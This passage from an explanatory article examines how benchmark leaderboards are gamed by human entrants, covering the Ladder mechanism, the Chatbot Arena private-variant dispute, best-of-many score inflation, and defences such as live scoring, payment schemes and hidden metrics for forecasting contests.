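The Ladder limits how much entrants can learn from their scores. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With n test cases and k submissions, the worst-case error of the published best score grows like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). When the leaderboard returns every score almost exactly, an entrant can use those scores to create an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. In a practical version of the Ladder, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

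Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. They found little overfitting, which shows that repeated submission does not always cause it, and the Ladder's ranking differed from the original by no more than chance would explain. The Ladder is weaker against entrants with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

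None of this helps a forecasting benchmark whose outcomes are public. A developer can download the data behind fev-bench or GIFT-Eval and score many versions of a model locally, and the organiser sees only the final version.

### Publishing the best of many

Private testing caused a public controversy at Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

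Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for a company with models on LMArena's leaderboard, tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap and that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows. The intervals do overlap, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the best score exploits noise. If the margins of roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would be overrated by about 21 points on average.

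The leaderboard, now called Arena, requires companies to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will publish (Arena, 2026). It removes models that are not public within two weeks of the score's release. This stops a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a public limit on private variants.

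Choosing the best of several variants also inflates scores in forecasting. On a benchmark of 100 independent tasks, a developer who tries ten equally good variants and submits the highest-scoring one can expect a win rate of about 58% against an equally good rival. The real gain would be smaller because variants of one model make similar errors, but many published leads are smaller too. Scoring the chosen variant on new outcomes removes this bias.

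### Defences and their limits

Scoring forecasts on future outcomes is the strongest defence against fitting the test set, because nobody can train on values that do not exist yet. *TS-Arena* (2025) registers forecasts before the outcomes occur, and LiveHouse-TS scores a model only on tasks issued after the model joined. This also guards against indirect leakage, in which a model was trained on related series from the same period, such as data from a neighbouring weather station. The size of the problem is uncertain. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) found a small effect in its own setting and warns against generalizing from it. Even with live scoring, a model can still benefit from having been trained on the same kind of data, as *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out. A trailing entrant is also still tempted to gamble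 in live contests that publish the standings.

Submission limits slow down repeated testing if the outcomes are hidden and each team has only one account. They also give honest developers fewer chances to find a bug.

Paying entrants by score removes the incentive to gamble for first place, and it need not cost the organiser anything. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) describes a scheme that pays each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of the others. These payments sum to zero, and forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. But a leaderboard's main reward is usually prestige, which the organiser can't hand out in proportion to the CRPS.

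*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes how paying forecasters by score can also distort their reports. If a question asks whether something will happen by December, a "yes" can pay out months before a "no". If a forecaster believes the chance is 50% and values the later payment at 90% of the earlier one, the best report under a payment based on the Brier score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 53%. Paying everyone on the same date removes this incentive.

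Secondary metrics can reveal distortions that the primary metric barely penalises. An entrant whose distributions are 10% too narrow will have 80% intervals that contain only about 75% of outcomes. On average, that shortfall becomes statistically significant after about 260 evenings, while the difference in CRPS from an honest rival takes about 920. Low coverage can come from strategy or ordinary overconfidence, so it justifies a closer look but not disqualification. If the organiser starts ranking by coverage, entrants will optimise for coverage too.

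### Hiding or rotating the metric

Keeping the metric secret would stop entrants from tuning their systems to it, but it would seriously harm honest entrants who submit point forecasts, because the forecaster of the power cut would have to guess whether to report 99, 60 or 22 minutes. Announcing that a coin toss will choose between MAE and MAPE does not help much, because the expected score is then an average of the two metrics, which again favours the 32-minute compromise.

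Keeping the metric secret harms entrants who submit distributions less than those who submit point forecasts, but it also does less to deter gaming. If the hidden metric were the log score, a slightly too narrow normal forecast would beat the honest one whenever the outcome fell within one standard deviation of the centre, which happens 68% of the time. Entrants would therefore still be tempted to narrow their forecasts if the metric rotated between the log score and the CRPS.

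Drawing the metric at random would also add luck for entrants whose forecasts are imperfect. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 70%. A forecast of 51% has a better expected Brier score than one of 90%, but a worse expected spherical score, although both scores are proper. A draw between these two metrics would decide which forecaster ranked higher. The organiser would also have to deposit a sealed, dated copy of the choice beforehand, or entrants would have to trust the organiser about when it was made.

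Hiding which quantile levels will be scored can discourage entrants from neglecting the tails. If the organiser asked for the whole distribution and drew the scored levels at random afterwards, entrants would have a reason to model all of it, and an honest forecast would still be the best report at every level. For most other purposes, it is better to hide the test outcomes and current standings, which honest entrants don't need in order to know what to forecast.
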